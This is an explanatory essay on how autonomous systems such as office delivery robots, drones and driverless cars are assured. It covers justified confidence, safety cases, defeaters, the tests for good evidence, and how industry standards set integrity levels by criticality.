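# What assurance means for autonomous systems: justified confidence, criticality and the quality of evidence

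## What does it mean to assure an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, crewless vessels and the small robots that carry packages round offices. Assuring such a system means giving people good reason to believe a specific claim about it, usually that it is safe enough for a particular job. These people are the operators, regulators, passengers and passers-by who will depend on the system or share a space with it.

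Assurance is older than autonomous systems. Until the mid-1970s, workplace safety in Britain relied on many detailed rules, adopted piecemeal over two centuries in response to events (Stroud, 2026, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*). The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal without prescribing how to meet it, and whoever chooses the method has to show that it works. After an accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that they had identified the major hazards and made the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable. Most regulated industries in Britain now use safety cases.

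### The definition, word by word

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary published jointly by ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The current edition, from December 2025, kept this wording unchanged from the 2019 edition it replaced.

The main noun in the definition is *grounds*. On this reading, assurance consists of test records, analyses, and the reasoning that connects them to a conclusion, all of which a person can inspect. A manufacturer that only reports feeling very sure has not provided assurance.

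Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, a paper from the Norwegian ship-classification company DNV, distinguishes two senses of *confidence*. One is statistical, as when an engineer gives the interval in which a failure rate probably lies. The other is a feeling, which grows with how coherent the information is and how easy it is to process. The definition allows both senses. But rare accidents and new technology yield too little data for good statistics, and a fluent story can produce the feeling with very little evidence. The definition therefore requires that confidence be *justified*. A person who is right for bad reasons does not have justified confidence, though philosophers disagree about what makes a reason good.

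Finally, assurance always concerns a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false. "An assured robot" is shorthand that leaves out what has been assured about the robot. The claim may be about the past or the future. A test log can establish that a robot stopped in time last Tuesday, but the building's manager wants to know whether it will stop in time next year.

### Three variants

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for robotics and autonomous systems, gives a shorter definition of assurance, "justified confidence in a property". Under this definition, assurance is the reader's confidence rather than the file that supports it. An excellent file that nobody has read therefore provides assurance under the international definition but not yet under York's. "Property" is also less specific than "claim". Safety is a property, but nobody can test for it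 until someone says how much safety, where and for how long.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. The change from "justified" to "sufficient" matters because "justified" concerns the quality of the reasons, while "sufficient" concerns whether they are enough for the decision at hand. Confidence can meet one standard without meeting the other. A commander in a hurry may find thin evidence sufficient, and an engineer may hold a well-founded belief that is still too weak a basis for putting a thousand vehicles on the road.

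A decision to deploy an autonomous system needs confidence that is both justified and sufficient. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case. On its own, this definition would let a careless stakeholder confer assurance, but Kapusta and colleagues partly prevent this by requiring that stakeholders can see the arguments and data behind each claim. The University of York's *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour* says, when discussing regulators, that confidence must be enough for a defensible decision to let the system operate, and York concedes that the required level is a subjective judgement.

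Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) describes assurance as a compelling case that a system is trustworthy. Its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes assurance from "ensurance", which would be a guarantee, and from insurance, which protects people, usually with money, against the effects of a bad event. Assurance gives people confidence that the event is unlikely, so an assured system can still fail without anyone having been dishonest or careless. Haugen names two mistakes that remain possible, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. In Dstl's terms, the first puts a system into use while it is still unsafe, and the second keeps a good system out of use.

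### One robot and its claim

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a robot that delivers small packages around an office. The robot drives itself, but a person loads and unloads it. Suppose the building manager asks whether it is safe.

ISO/IEC/IEEE require a claim to specify a clearly defined property, limits on its value, limits on how uncertain that value may be, a duration and a set of conditions. "The robot is safe" does not meet these requirements. A claim that does, with invented figures, would be: "For twelve months from installation, this model running this software will strike a person no more than once in 100,000 hours of driving in the corridors of floors two and three during office hours, and the evidence supports that limit at 95 per cent confidence."

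The claim has to name the system because evidence about one version often does not apply to another. Dstl points out that tests mostly give confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and computing hardware, so changing any of them calls for new tests.

An assurance claim has to name the setting because confidence rests on beliefs about both the system and its environment (Rushby, 2017, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*). Some sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot detect a translucent door, so a robot that is safe among plasterboard may be dangerous among glass. Engineers call the conditions of place, weather, traffic and use for which they design a system its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from driverless cars; Hawkins and colleagues prefer "operational domain model" for autonomous systems in general. They also warn that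 an ODD can have too little or too much detail. One that lists "doors" without their material does not distinguish glass doors from others, and one that lists everything produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

The period matters because sensors degrade, materials weaken and buildings change. Stroud gives the example of a car that passed Britain's annual roadworthiness test in April 2026. Its certificate runs to April 2027 but also records a nail in a front tyre, and few drivers would take the pass as evidence about that tyre eleven months later. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) makes the more general point that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so its makers should state how sensitive it is to changes in that context and, ideally, keep revising it. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary does not cover the assurance of services in continuing operation, whereas the definition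 from Kapusta and colleagues makes continued oversight a condition of calling a system assured.

Once the manager has a proper claim, the developer can start to support it. Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into two parts, that the robot is safe inside its operating context and that it stays safe if it ends up outside, say because someone has propped open the door to the loading bay. Each part breaks down into smaller claims. One might be that the robot stops in time when it and a person approach a blind corner from opposite sides. The *evidence* for this could be logs of trial runs with a dummy, measurements of braking distance and an inspection of the sensor. The *argument* is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. Claims, argument and evidence, set out so that an outsider can audit them, make up an *assurance case*, which is called a safety case when the claim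 is about safety.

ISO/IEC/IEEE want the argument to be sound, in the logician's sense. Take this one:

1. The robot brakes in time for every person its sensor detects.
2. Its sensor detects every person in the corridors.
3. Therefore the robot brakes in time for every person in the corridors.

The argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But if a glass door on floor three confuses the sensor, the second premise is false and the argument is unsound, even though every braking record is accurate. The door is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt some part of the case. If nobody has checked whether floor three has glass doors, that gap in knowledge is an *assurance deficit*. Dstl advises developers to look for such problems by trying to make the system misbehave, and suspects that a team with no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

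Evidence comes from *verification*, which checks the robot against its specification, and *validation*, which checks the specification against the real need. Dstl phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A robot can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification requires a stop half a metre short of any obstacle, engineers can verify this with a tape measure, but they still need to validate that half a metre is enough when someone hurries round a corner.

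### What assurance is often mistaken for

Safety is a property of a robot in the building where it operates, while assurance concerns what people know about the robot. A robot may be safe even if nobody has ever tested it, and it may be unsafe despite impressive documentation because, as Haugen remarks, good reasoning does not guarantee a true conclusion.

ISO/IEC/IEEE also observe that work that reduces uncertainty can be worth paying for even if the estimate doesn't change. Suppose the robot brakes late in 1 of 100 independent trial stops. The best estimate of the rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. After 10,000 stops, 100 of them late, the estimate is still 1 per cent, but the interval has shrunk to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The extra trials did not improve the brakes, but they gave the manager enough certainty to make a decision.

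Risk reduction changes the machine or the way people use it. Fitting a soft bumper reduces risk, as does halving the speed limit. Haugen therefore treats assurance as purely epistemic, meaning that it concerns only knowledge, and assigns intervention in the world to risk management. How clear this distinction is depends on the definition of risk. Haugen counts uncertainty as part of risk, so better knowledge lowers the risk by itself. York defines risk as severity multiplied by probability, so a thousand extra tests alone leave the person at the corner in just as much danger. In practice the two activities support each other, because tests find faults and developers make the robot safer by repairing them.

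For Haugen, a system or its maker can merit confidence by demonstrating capability, but trust depends on intentions and must be earned over time. People give trust without grounds and withhold it despite good grounds. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, also treats trust, justified confidence, assurance and trustworthiness as separate concepts that all affect whether users will adopt a system.

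Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets set requirements. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists it as an assurance activity, alongside compliance with standards, verification and validation. A certificate can therefore be part of the grounds for confidence, but how much it contributes depends on the standard behind it. Engineers often accept compliance with an international standard without further questions, which is reasonable for a mature technology because the standard distils what has worked. Haugen doubts that this is reasonable for AI. A standard for a technology with no settled practice can draw on little experience, so the assessor may have to keep asking why compliance should make a claim about the system true.

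### What autonomy changes

In York's sense, an autonomous system makes decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that require some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils also acts without human control, but York would call it automatic. In Aerospace America's *Scaling autonomy*, automation executes a defined task, while an autonomous system has delegated authority to choose how to pursue a goal within bounds.

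Sources disagree about whether autonomy requires artificial intelligence. Dstl includes AI in its definition. Aerospace America treats them as separate because some autonomous systems contain no machine learning and many learned models have no authority to act. The second usage is better for assurance because delegated decisions and learned behaviour are separate sources of difficulty, and a system may have either without the other.

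When a system takes over decisions from a person, its assurance case must cover those decisions too. The maker of a trolley pushed by a porter can argue about wheels and brakes, because the porter looks round the corner. If a robot replaces the porter, looking and judging become part of the product, and both are hard to specify. Dstl explains that in conventional engineering, engineers break a broad intention down into precise requirements, then combine the test results into a conclusion about the whole system. An intention such as "take care near people" is harder to break down this way, and the evidence is harder to combine.

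The other difficulty is the setting. Hawkins and colleagues hold that too many situations may arise in a complex, open place such as an urban street for anyone to list them all. An ODD narrows the range of situations, but it will still include some that nobody identified, and these are dangerous because nobody assessed them or planned for them. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data. Kapusta and colleagues give the extreme example of a passenger jet landing on a highway, which is unlikely, but people expect a driverless car to avoid the jet if it happens. As Dstl notes, these systems are valuable because they can respond to the unforeseen, but this ability also makes them hard to assure.

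How much of the older practice survives is in dispute. *Assured Autonomy* calls for a major rethink and warns against merely adapting existing methods. *The Safety of Autonomy* takes the more conservative position that autonomous systems do not overturn established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, though the methods need additions and revisions. The conservative position looks stronger for the concepts. The office robot needed no new meaning for "claim" or "evidence", and Hawkins and colleagues present their guidance as a supplement to an ordinary safety process. The call for a rethink has more force when it comes to gathering the evidence, since any set of tests can now only sample what the system will meet. An assessor can put four tests to whatever the developer offers:

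- **Completeness:** the evidence covers every part of the claim and all the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold.
- **Correctness:** the data, measurements and analyses are accurate.
- **Relevance:** the evidence bears on this claim, about this system, in this setting.
- **Objectivity:** competent people with no stake in the approval would read the evidence the same way.

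## When is confidence in a system justified?

All four tests assume that some reasons for believing a claim are better than others. Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief, and few people objected until the twentieth century. Rushby retells a counterexample from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but she would also have believed it was two o'clock if she had looked at half past three. Rushby faults her, as he would an engineer, for not considering the hazard of a faulty clock and not looking for another clock.

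An assessor could be in Alice's position. She approves the office robot because its log shows a thousand stops in time, but she does not know that the logging program writes "stopped in time" whenever the wheels stop turning, even if they stop because the robot has hit someone. If the robot happens to be safe, her approval does no harm. But a dangerous robot would have produced the same log, and she would have approved it too. Haugen quotes the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, who holds that someone "very confident but for the wrong reasons" lacks knowledge. The assessor also lacks assurance, however confident she is, because the log is not grounds for believing the robot is safe.

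*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes what goes wrong when an assurance case lacks claims, evidence or a sound argument connecting them. Claims without evidence produce unfounded confidence. Unfocused testing produces evidence without claims, which informs no judgement. A case with claims and evidence but no sound argument is the most deceptive, because it looks like assurance. The assessor had a claim and a thousand records, but nobody had examined whether the records supported the claim.

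### Where the reasons stop

Haugen's account starts by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty is a matter of chance, such as whether someone steps round the corner just as the robot arrives, and studying the robot will not change it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing a fact that somebody could find out, such as whether the brakes fade when hot. Assurance generates knowledge, which reduces epistemic uncertainty, and confidence may rise as that uncertainty falls.

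Knowledge needs justification, and anyone can ask what justifies the justification. For example, we may believe that a robot brakes in time because trials showed it, and believe the trials because a technician calibrated the timer, but someone can still ask why we trust the calibration. In principle these questions never end, and Haugen considers two ways of ending them. Foundationalists stop at propositions that need no further support. Coherentists instead ask that the propositions support one another, which critics say allows circular argument. Haugen combines the two approaches, arguing that the propositions should cohere and that each chain of justification should end in something self-justified.

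The combination is sensible, because evidence can be consistent and still be wrong. If the robot's log is wrong, a summary of the log and a letter citing the summary will repeat the error and agree with it perfectly. But few chains of justification in engineering reach anything self-evident. Haugen accepts that people may dispute whether they have reached that level, or may decide that the next step isn't worth taking. Many chains stop at compliance with a standard, which he distrusts as a stopping point for AI, and some uncertainty remains.

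Haugen does not think there is a universal threshold at which a person should accept a claim. The threshold people use varies with the risk of being wrong, their prior beliefs and how easily rhetoric sways them, but only the risk should count. He would therefore have assessors grade a justification by its objectivity, which covers how people produce evidence, reason about it and check one another. He would not let them grade it by whether it seems "very reasonable", because what seems reasonable to a person depends largely on what that person already thinks.

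The assessor knows that she must stop asking questions somewhere, but she still does not know whether she may stop at the timer.

### A stricter criterion

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that confidence in a claim is justified when it is *indefeasible*, a criterion they take from epistemology. Confidence is indefeasible when people have attended to every doubt they have identified and are sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they add that once a case meets this criterion, developers may stop building it and assessors may stop questioning it.

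The criterion concerns only facts that would change the conclusion. The building manager would keep using the robot if she learned that the carpet is two years older than the file states, but she would withdraw it if she learned of a glass door that the sensor cannot detect. Rushby describes beliefs that meet the criterion by paraphrasing a slogan, "what you don't know can't hurt you". Alice's belief is true but fails the criterion, because learning that the clock has stopped would overturn it.

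Bloomfield and Rushby also ask more of the argument than many assurance cases provide. Steps in an argument are often inductive, meaning that the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it. They want the finished steps to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Rushby's reason is worth following. Take an inductive step:

*p*₁ and *p*₂ suggest *c*.

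If the step is any good, then adding some further claim *a* should close the gap:

*p*₁, *p*₂ and *a* together imply *c*.

If nobody can think of a suitable *a*, the step is a fallacy. Otherwise, the argument should state *a* so that others can ask what supports it. Leaving the step inductive means accepting a gap of unknown size in the argument.

For the robot, *p*₁ might be that it copes with blind corners, *p*₂ that it copes with wet floors, and *c* that it copes with every hazard in the building. The missing *a* is that blind corners and wet floors are the only hazards. Writing *a* down helps because it is then obviously false. After a proper hazard analysis, the list will be longer and *a* will be more plausible, but it will still need support.

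Nobody is omniscient, so nobody can be certain that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby accepts that, strictly speaking, every assurance case is inductive for this reason. But here the doubt applies to a particular claim rather than to the whole argument, so an assessor can ask which method of hazard analysis the team used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. While a case is unfinished, Bloomfield and Rushby would even let developers insert a placeholder claim, with no evidence under it, as a reminder that something is missing.

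### How a defeater attacks a case

Epistemologists sort defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. (Usage varies: Bloomfield and Rushby also call it undercutting when there is simply too little evidence.)

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example that can serve for all three. A small drone flies beyond its operator's sight. Its assurance case claims that its detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The system combines radar, a camera and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, and the argument rests on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. In some conditions, such as glare from a low sun or partial cloud, the sensors disagree.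 The system's confidence then drops, and the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

In the example, the drone began its avoidance manoeuvre late on two of eight test flights. This weakens the *claim* first, because it is direct evidence against the word "reliably".

The same weakness can undermine the evidence. A developer might offer the system's own confidence scores to show that it detects aircraft well, but Gohar and colleagues explain that these scores become a poor guide to detection when the sensors are out of calibration.

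The subtlest attack is on the *argument step*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each sensor misses one aircraft in 100 when tested alone, and that the test records are accurate. If the misses are independent, all three sensors will miss the same aircraft once in a million cases (100 × 100 × 100), but if they always miss the same aircraft, the figure is still one in 100. Gohar and colleagues say that combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies correlated errors, so the argument is wrong to assume that the drone's sensors miss aircraft independently. Its conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the test records, even though they are accurate.

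Rushby does not find the threefold classification very helpful. The drone example suggests why, since the same fault received all three labels depending on what the developer had chosen to argue. How the developer responds to a defeater matters more. Until the defeater is dealt with, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the claim it attacks as unsupported rather than false, because doubt about the sensors does not prove that the drone will miss an aircraft. The developer can refute the defeater with an argument, change the system or the case so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept it as a remaining doubt if the consequences are insignificant.

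In the example, the developer limits the angles of the camera mount so that the camera never points too near the sun. Some airframes cannot accommodate this change, and although it addresses glare, it does not obviously address radar clutter, another cause of disagreement that Gohar and colleagues list. They record a remaining risk of missed aircraft, to be handled by cautious alerts and, if necessary, a quick descent or landing, and they leave the defeater open. By the indefeasibility criterion, the claim about "all nearby airborne hazards" cannot yet be accepted. The developer would have to fix more of the fault or narrow the claim, perhaps by excluding flight in mixed visibility.

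Rushby's more realistic form of the criterion requires only that people be unable to imagine new evidence that would change their belief. Taken literally, this is easiest to meet for assessors who lack imagination. A failure to find defeaters therefore supports confidence only if capable people have looked hard for them. Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. That team has the easier task, since one strong defeater is enough. Gohar and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, which they call defeater hacking. A developer lists and answers many trivial doubts, leaves out the serious ones and points to the length of the list.

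### Is indefeasibility attainable in the open?

The criterion requires people to be sure about doubts they have not thought of. This may be possible for a lift, but it looks hopeless for a car in city traffic. Rushby's own work supports this objection. He writes that assurance rests on the assumptions that people can predict how the system will behave in the world and that, with enough effort, they can gain nearly omniscient insight into that behaviour. He finds these assumptions credible only in highly constrained circumstances.

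Confidence in traditional aircraft systems is justified because engineers understand airflow over a wing very well, the mechanical parts fail in familiar ways, and the people involved are trained and disciplined. Even so, regulators add further constraints. An aircraft's control surfaces must respond differently in slow flight near the ground and in fast flight through thin air. One adaptive program could handle the whole range, but such programs are considered too unpredictable, so manufacturers use as many as 30 separately certified control laws, with complex rules for switching between them. City streets lack comparable discipline, especially among pedestrians.

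Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that their paper mainly addresses traditional systems such as flight control and nuclear power generation. They tie justified confidence to a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that gaps in assurance must be closed before autonomous systems that use AI can match the integrity of conventional ones. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would let developers judge more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete.

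Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection that nobody can remove every doubt by arguing that nobody has to. A case can be indefeasible and still contain *residual doubts*, provided that the developers know about them, have examined them and have consciously decided that they do not change the conclusion. The developers must justify each decision by combining the likelihood that they were wrong to dismiss the doubt with the worst consequence of being wrong, and showing that the resulting risk falls below a set threshold.

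Doubts above the threshold are *significant*, and the developers must eliminate or mitigate them rather than accept them as residual. A *minor* doubt falls below the threshold on its own, but many together might exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automatic software checker that leaves the items it cannot decide to human reviewers, who make mistakes. Ten such items might be acceptable, but a hundred might not be. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if its total stays below the threshold. *Negligible* doubts, such as a checker's complaints about programming style, do not matter even in large numbers. A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible doubts.

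Confidence in a system can be justified despite residual doubts, provided they are insignificant. On an open street, the harder problem is doubts that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that people do not know about, and in city traffic there may always be some. Developers could add "our list of hazards may be incomplete" as another residual doubt, but they would then have to estimate how likely that is and how bad the worst outcome could be. They might manage this for a slow robot in two corridors. For a car at 50 kilometres an hour, the likelihood is hard to estimate and the worst outcome is several deaths. That makes the doubt significant, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules it counts as a defeater again.

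The objection succeeds against ambitious claims about open environments, but the criterion can still be useful there if developers make weaker claims. Rushby points out that a weaker property may be predictable where a stronger one is not. A developer who cannot show that a complex controller always selects good actions may still be able to show that a simple monitor detects when the system is close to leaving safe conditions, and that a cruder, verified controller then takes over. Developers could instead treat indefeasibility as an ideal and report how far the case falls short. This is honest, but it gives up the stopping rule, which was much of the criterion's appeal.

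### Four ways for evidence to fail

Indefeasibility requires assessors to look for doubts but doesn't specify where to look. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for Dstl, provides some help, with generic templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence. For the evidence itself, assessors can draw up a short list of places to look by asking how evidence that looks good can mislead.

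Suppose the office robot's developer reports that the robot stopped in time in all 1,000 trials at a blind corner. A month after installation, the robot hits someone at a blind corner. If neither bad luck nor faulty logic explains the collision, what might have been wrong with the trials?

The test of *completeness* is whether the evidence has gaps. For example, the developer may have run every trial with the lights on, while the cleaners work with half of them off. The records could all be true and still not cover the dark corridor.

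The evidence may lack *correctness*. If the timer ran slow, the robot took longer to stop than the records show, and another thousand trials with the same timer would repeat the error.

The trials may have lacked *relevance*, perhaps because they used last spring's software. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case involving a *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether a system has passed each test. The oracle performed well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Without knowing more about those changes, an assessor would expect the same good record whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value, although nothing in it is false.

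Finally, the evidence may have been biased. Perhaps the team blamed each late stop on "set-up error", left it out and carried on until it had 1,000 good stops. The trials would then lack *objectivity*, because an outsider would have counted the late stops. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored. They would therefore replace the claim "passed N tests" with one about N successive successes and no other failures.

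Bias usually weakens evidence by making it incomplete, incorrect or irrelevant. A hopeful team skips the hard trials, misreads the doubtful ones or tests whatever is easiest. Objectivity still matters as a separate criterion because assessors check only a sample of the evidence, and it affects how far they can rely on the rest. Honest mistakes in the unchecked part partly cancel out, but the mistakes of a team that wants approval tend to favour the system. An assessor who could check everything would not need the separate criterion, since evidence that is complete, correct and relevant is no worse because an interested party collected it.

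An argument can be bad even when its evidence passes all four tests. The drone's bench tests could be complete, correct, relevant and objective as evidence about each sensor, but they would not show that three good sensors make a better system.

### Where the four tests come from

The four tests summarise criteria from several frameworks, each with its own vocabulary. Financial auditors must obtain evidence that is sufficient and appropriate, where "appropriate" means relevant and reliable. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, calls for data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020), a doctoral thesis sponsored by Dstl, looks at how courts, medicine and government judge evidence, and settles on five attributes for software: confidence, quality,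 contribution, sufficiency and independence. The lists match up roughly as follows.

| Framework | Is anything missing? | Is anything wrong? | Is it to the point? | Is it biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing standards | sufficient | reliable | relevant | partly under "reliable" |
| JSP 936 (data) | complete | accurate | relevant | balanced |
| Standish | sufficiency | quality | contribution | no direct equivalent |

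Several of these matches are loose. Auditors use "sufficient" to describe the quantity of evidence, while Standish uses it to describe whether any needed evidence is missing. In his example, a developer has evidence from the design, coding and testing of some software but none from the stage that set its requirements, and more test results would not supply it. His "contribution" is a matter of degree and measures how much weight an item of evidence carries for the claim above it. An item of very low quality but high contribution can count against the claim.

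The column for bias is the weakest. "Balanced" describes the mix of cases in a dataset, which can be lopsided without anyone having wanted it so. Standish's "independence" looks like the missing entry, but he means that different items of evidence give different perspectives on a claim. Two tests can be independent in this sense although the same hopeful engineer ran both. (His remaining attribute, confidence, is an overall measure that he derives from the others.)

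*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) reports a similar gap in engineering standards, which contain little about objectivity or the strength of knowledge. It suggests that the standards' writers presumably assume compliance ensures both. The one exception it names is DNV's recommended practice RP-0671, which sets explicit requirements for objectivity and strength of knowledge in new technologies and new applications. On this view, different teams may build different assurance cases for the same system, and all may be acceptable if their grounds are strong and objective enough.

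The four tests do not define how much evidence is enough. Auditors need more evidence when they judge the risk of a serious misstatement to be higher. Similarly, a hundred well-run trials might satisfy all four tests for a robot that carries parcels at walking pace, but nobody would accept so few for an airliner's flight controls.

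## How does criticality set the confidence required?

An airliner's flight controls need more evidence than an office robot. To decide which analyses to run, engineers grade each function by its *criticality*, which is how much harm its failure could cause. The grade, called an *integrity level*, sets how rigorous the function's development and evidence must be. The University of York still lists its own practical guidance on this judgement as "To be determined". It directs regulators to their industry's standards for help, or to a case-by-case assessment of risk where no standards exist.

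In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly find that the standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial plant share the principle that confidence in software should be commensurate with its contribution to the risk of the whole system. This is partly because budgets are limited, and a team that spends money proving that a robot's status lights are correct has less left for checking its brakes.

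### From a hazard to a level

The car industry's scheme is the easiest to follow step by step. It comes from ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the international standard that covers malfunctions in road vehicles' electronics. Its levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. The scheme can be applied, for example, to a function that steers a car to keep it in its lane on a motorway.

The engineers first identify the *hazard*. The function might steer too hard, steer when it should not, or stop steering without warning. If it stops steering at 110 kilometres an hour, the car could drift into the next lane. The same fault in a car park would do far less damage, so engineers rate the fault together with the situation. They also ignore any built-in safety mechanism at this stage. Otherwise a team could lower the level by promising a backup that it had not yet built.

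Next they judge *severity*, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be). A motorway collision is S3.

*Exposure* is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. The top rating, E4, covers situations that make up more than a tenth of operating time, and we can assume this car spends that much of its time on motorways. Exposure does not include how often the function fails, because the level will limit the failure rate and so the engineers cannot also use that rate to choose the level.

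The last rating is *controllability*, the chance that the driver or someone else in danger can prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99 per cent of people could prevent it. C2 covers 90 to 99 per cent, and C3 anything lower. A driver with both hands on the wheel would feel the car drift and correct it, so the rating here is C1.

ISO 26262 gives the resulting level in a table, but for ratings of 1 and above the table amounts to a sum:

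*S* + *E* + *C* = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The lane-keeping function scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which makes it level B.

The engineers can now look up the evidence they need. At level B the standard highly recommends tests that follow every branch of the program. At level D it also highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome alone, which requires many more test cases. The target for dangerous random hardware failures falls from one per 10 million hours at level B to one per 100 million at level D, and reviewers must be more independent of the people who did the work.

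Other industries use different schemes. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) covers electronic safety systems in any sector, and many sector standards, including the one for cars, derive from it. IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation.

| | IEC 61508 | IEEE 1012 |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | a safety function | a system, or a software or hardware element |
| Levels | 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest | 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest |
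| What decides the level | how much the function must reduce a risk to people or the environment | how bad the consequence is and how likely the conditions that lead to it are |
| Failure rate attached | yes; in continuous use, from 1 in 100,000 hours at the loose end of level 1 to 1 in a billion at the strict end of level 4 | none |
| What the level fixes | the failure target and the recommended techniques | the minimum verification and validation tasks and their rigour |

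"Level 4" therefore means different things in the two standards. In IEC 61508, it includes a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous running, while IEEE 1012 specifies how much checking is required but sets no failure rate.

### When nobody is left to recover

In the lane-keeping example, the level rises as the driver does less, even though the software, the road and the injuries stay the same. If the driver takes her hands off the wheel but keeps watching the road, she will react later, and controllability might fall to C2. That would make the sum 9 and move the function to level C. With no driver, the rating is C3 and the level is D, two levels higher than at the start, because the person who could have corrected the function's mistakes is gone. Other road users might still swerve, and engineers can count them under the standard, but they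 will have very little time.

A machine can also provide the recovery. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly compare the Boeing 777 with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The 777's primary flight computer is the only means of controlling the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so its developers gave it the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole also needed the highest level, but it consists of a computerised system and a separate hard-wired one. Because the two fail in sufficiently independent ways, the risk can be divided between them, and the software needs less evidence than it would alone. To use invented figures, if a plant can tolerate one failure in 10 million demands, its computerised system could fail once in 10,000 and its hard-wired system once in 1,000. As with the drone's sensors, multiplying the two rates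 is valid only if the failures are independent.

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended in 2023), explicitly accounts for the chance of recovery. Its users rate most hazards by severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with a *software control category*, because the probability that a single software function will fail is very hard to establish. The category describes how much authority the software has and who or what could step in. Severity and control category together determine a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work.

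| Software control category | Authority of the software | Index if the result could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a failure and intervene in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or has independent backups | 2 |
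| 4. Influential | informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | controls nothing that affects safety and supplies no safety information | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis.

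*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) discusses a hypothetical vessel that uses cameras and a neural network to avoid collisions. If a watchkeeper has to approve the network's proposed course changes, the software fits category 3. If the network changes course by itself, the software moves to category 2 or 1, and its index for a fatal collision changes from 2 to 1, which is more critical. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, similarly distinguishes AI that can make automated decisions from AI that cannot. Barker and colleagues conclude that the safety target must rise when a vessel's AI becomes able to make such decisions.

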